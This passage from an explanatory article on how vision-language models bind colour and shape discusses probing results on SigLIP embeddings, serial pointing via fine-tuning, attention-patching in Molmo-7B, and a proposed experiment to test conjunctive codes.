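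Probes that read either of two single vectors for the whole image were 3.2% to 3.5% accurate, barely above the chance level of 2.8%. A probe that first used attention to select patches reached 93.5%, and one that received the target's location reached 99.3%. All the probes were almost perfect when the target appeared alone.

Averaging explains most of the loss. SigLIP divides the image into 729 patches, and the target fits into four or fewer. Changing the target therefore moves the average embedding by at most 4/729, or about 0.5%, of the average change in those patches, while the many distractors also vary from image to image. An analyst who tested only the average would wrongly conclude that SigLIP does not encode the target's colour and shape.

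The successful probe doesn't require a conjunctive code either. Every target has one of three target colours and one of two target shapes. Suppose the patch embeddings are compositional, and a single query adds one point for a target colour and one for a target shape. The target then scores 2 and any distractor scores at most 1. If the attention is sharp enough, it selects the target, and the probe can read both features from a sum without ambiguity. Compositional embeddings are therefore compatible with a probe failing after averaging and succeeding after selection.

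The gap was smaller on photographs. Michalkiewicz and colleagues asked for the colours of two objects of the same kind and again required both answers to be correct. Single vectors scored about 4%, attention guided by the question 17%, and a probe that received the object's location 33%. The researchers attribute the low top score partly to unreliable colour labels.

Huang and colleagues point out that probes measure what an outside readout can recover, which may not be what the model uses. A model can therefore make binding errors even when probe results are nearly perfect.

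### Pointing to one object at a time

If binding errors come from processing several objects at once, they should disappear when a model attends to each object separately. Haputhanthri and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Gemma-3-12B and LLaVA-1.5-7B to write each object's coordinates before answering. They report that this eliminated binding errors and helped the models generalise to new combinations in counting and visual search.

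They also examined Molmo-7B, whose developers had already trained it to point. While it wrote an object's coordinates, its attention centred on that object, most precisely in layer 19 of the language model. The researchers then replaced its attention pattern for one object with its pattern for another. This made the model more likely to write the second object's coordinates, and the effect was strongest in layer 19. This is direct evidence that the model uses its attention to determine where to point.

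Haputhanthri and colleagues conclude that serial attention can solve the binding problem for vision-language models. The result fits their account of compositional interference, since a sum of features is unambiguous when there is only one object. But attending to one object at a time would also help with most other sources of error, including poorly encoded positions and averaging that dilutes small objects. Fine-tuning also gives the model practice on the task and additional text to use. The improvement is good evidence that the errors depend on how the model processes a crowded scene, but only weakly indicates whether its embeddings are compositional or conjunctive.

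To test the code itself, an analyst could change the embeddings while the model is running. They could split each object's patch embeddings into a common part, colour and shape parts, and a conjunctive remainder, as described earlier, then subtract only the remainder and let the model answer as usual. If the model could still name single colours and shapes but confused which belonged together, that would be evidence that it uses the remainder to bind them. Subtracting the remainders of other conjunctions instead would show how much damage any change of that size does. Unlike the removal experiment with CLIP, this test uses the model's own later layers as the readout, which matters because a newly trained probe could find information that those layers never use.
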